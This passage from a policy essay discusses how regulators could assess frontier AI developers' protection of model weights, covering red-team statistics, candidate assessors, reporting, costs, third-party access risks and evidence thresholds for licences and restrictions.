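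Even these figures are optimistic, because real attempts are not independent. The same firm tends to send the same people with the same tools, so they will probably keep missing any weakness they miss the first time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Company C has a flaw that a real syndicate would find and this team can't. After thirty failed attempts by the team, the chance is still 20%. The defenders also learn. They may repair something after each attempt, so the thirtieth attempt tests a different system from the first, or they may recognise the team's habits and stop it faster than they would stop a stranger.

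Using different firms with different starting points reduces the problem. A regulator can also learn more for the same money by testing SL3's two layers of defence separately. If the assessor switches off one layer in a copy of the system and 14 attempts on the other fail, that layer's failure rate is probably below 20%. If 14 attempts on the other layer also fail, and the layers are independent, an attacker would get through both less than 4% of the time, with about 90% confidence. Twenty-eight failed attempts on the whole system would only show that an attacker would probably get through less than about 10% of the time. But the calculation is invalid if one administrator can turn off both layers, so the assessor has to check for that first.

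A successful attack is far more informative than a failed one because it identifies a route that the developer can close and another team can test. Neither result establishes a precise success rate.

### Who could do the work

| Assessor | Skill | Clearances | Independence | Power over an unwilling developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private auditors | Can imitate OC3 and some OC4 attackers | Varies by firm | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | None |
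| Federally funded research centres | Experience in AI and cybersecurity projects for the government | Work in secure facilities | No money from developers, but reliant on a government sponsor | None |
| Intelligence agencies | Best knowledge of how states attack | Yes | Independent of developers, with interests of their own | None under current voluntary programmes |

Private firms could do an SL3 assessment now. Gekker and colleagues write that commercial teams are generally available to imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price. The larger difficulty is independence. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and warn that an auditor may soften a finding to win the next contract even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. In other fields, an audit firm's independence usually comes into question once a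 single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, and there are hardly that many such developers. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by choosing the audit firm itself and billing the developer.

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed using federally funded research and development centres, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for the classified test of models' hacking abilities under Executive Order 14409. Cleared federal agencies would make the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. The Federation objects that one official, the director of the NSA, both sets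 the test's standard and decides who meets it. The proposal doesn't cover the protection of weights, but the same objection would apply to an agency that wrote a security standard and also judged compliance. The centres would be well suited to assessing weight security, although one that relies on the Defense Department for its income might hesitate to fail a developer whose models the department badly wants.

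Only intelligence agencies can test defences against capable states using realistic methods and current knowledge of what those states are doing. But they may also want something from a developer, such as early access to its models, and foreign customers might not want the NSA to have access to the systems that handle their data. RAND's warning about a developer's own government also applies, because an agency that learns how to break into a developer's systems could use that knowledge later.

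The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, encourages this kind of help. It gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint AI red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, and better physical and cyber security for data centres.

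Only "willing" developers would take part, which limits what a regulator could do with the results. A developer with weak defences can decline, and the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish the participants or the findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies a similar risk of gaps in Executive Order 14409's voluntary reviews if major developers don't participate. "Joint AI red-team exercises" could also mean attempts to misuse a model, which would not test how its developer protects the weights. The memorandum orders agencies to write baseline AI security practices and standard test methods, but these are for the government's own national security work.

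The offer to help with vetting may be the most useful part for SL3. According to Gekker and colleagues, commercial background checks usually cover only criminal records and past employment, whereas a government clearance also looks into finances, foreign contacts and travel. A private assessor can confirm that Company C screens its staff every six months but can't find out, even with a red-team exercise, whether an employee has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer.

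### What the regulator would see

The regulator doesn't need the method of attack to act on Company C's result. It could receive a signed statement like this one:

"Between April and December we examined five of the six sites that hold the model weights. On 20 December all five had the SL3 measures in place. A team of ten, given employee credentials and four months, took a test file from one site. After the weakness they used was repaired, a second team of ten tried to take a file and failed. Two less serious weaknesses remain open and are due to be repaired by 31 January. The developer refused none of our requests. Our fee for this assessment is our only income from the developer."

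Each sentence in the statement is specific enough to be false, but the statement leaves out which site failed, how the team got in and who can copy the weights. A public version could also leave out the unfixed weaknesses.

The regulator also needs some way to check the assessor. Its officials could read the full report on the assessor's premises without taking a copy, as companies already arrange when a buyer examines a rival's secrets before a merger. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow financial auditors in drawing the unfavourable conclusion when a developer withholds evidence without a good reason. A regulator should insist on this, because otherwise a developer could avoid a bad finding by refusing to hand over the evidence.

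### Cost, false confidence and the auditor as a risk

An AAL-2 audit and one OC3 exercise would together cost around $2 million, or 0.4% of the annual revenue at which the state laws' main duties begin. With two exercises, as in Company C's case, the total would be about $3 million. A large developer can afford that. Staff time is scarcer, because the engineers who answer an assessor's questions would otherwise be fixing weaknesses. This is a good reason to assess only the handful of companies whose models would be dangerous if stolen.

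A more serious objection is that assessments could create false confidence. Gekker and colleagues warn that poorly designed assessments could turn into box-ticking, with companies improving their scores instead of their defences. A clean report that is wrong could also make things worse, because the regulator may stop asking questions for a year. Reporting the size of the team, the tactics the developer forbade and the sites nobody examined would make a weak assessment easier to recognise. Gekker and colleagues also point to nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor. Resident inspectors at a few frontier developers would notice changes that an annual visit misses, though inspectors who work beside a company's staff for years may become too sympathetic to the company.

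An assessor also gives attackers another way in. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts to sort the security risks of letting outsiders evaluate models into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from what the evaluator sees
- tampering
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
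- stolen login details
- access that continues after the work ends

The risks of giving evaluators access are real, although Google supported the project and developers have an interest in emphasising them. One example is Company C's forgotten copy at a testing firm. Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar remedies, including giving each evaluator only the access the task needs and ending it on a fixed date.

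An assessment of weight security can be safer than a model evaluation, because the assessor needs to see who can copy the weights but never needs a copy. The report is dangerous, though, because it describes how to break in. The developer should fix the worst weaknesses before anyone describes them in full. Officials can avoid creating another target for attackers by reading the report on the assessor's premises. The Congressional Research Service sees that risk in the sensitive model details the government gathers under Executive Order 14409.

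### The minimum for each act

An official can demand answers from a developer without an assessment if they have a specific question, a reason to think the answer matters, and a law that obliges the developer to reply. Company C's one-sentence claim would be reason enough to ask where its weights are and how many people can copy them. The official could also demand an assessment, which is the natural next step if the answers are poor.

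For a licence condition at SL3, the regulator needs a dated written standard, a list of every place that holds the weights, and an assessor the developer doesn't choose. The assessor should work at about AAL-2, using evidence from live systems and at least one simulated OC3 attack that fails when run after the last major repair. The licence should name the events that void it and give officials the right to read the full report. At SL4, state agencies would have to take part in the testing. No regulator could yet responsibly certify that a developer meets a licence condition at SL5.

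A restriction needs a finding that someone else can confirm, such as a way to reach the weights that a second team has reproduced. In the first section's example, a failed audit left about a 90% chance that the developer fell short of the security standard, and a lasting restriction required 95%. Suppose testers trying to reach the weights succeed against 60% of developers that fall short and 20% of those that meet the standard. If the test's errors are independent of the audit's, a success raises the chance from 90% to just over 96%, which is enough for a lasting restriction. Officials also have to show that theft would matter, which it wouldn't if anyone could already download an equally capable model.

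One credible report of an unfixed vulnerability could justify a short restriction, as could a developer's refusal to admit an assessor with a legal right to enter. In either case, the order should name the repair or inspection that would end the restriction. Commerce's letter of 12 June to Anthropic did not do this.
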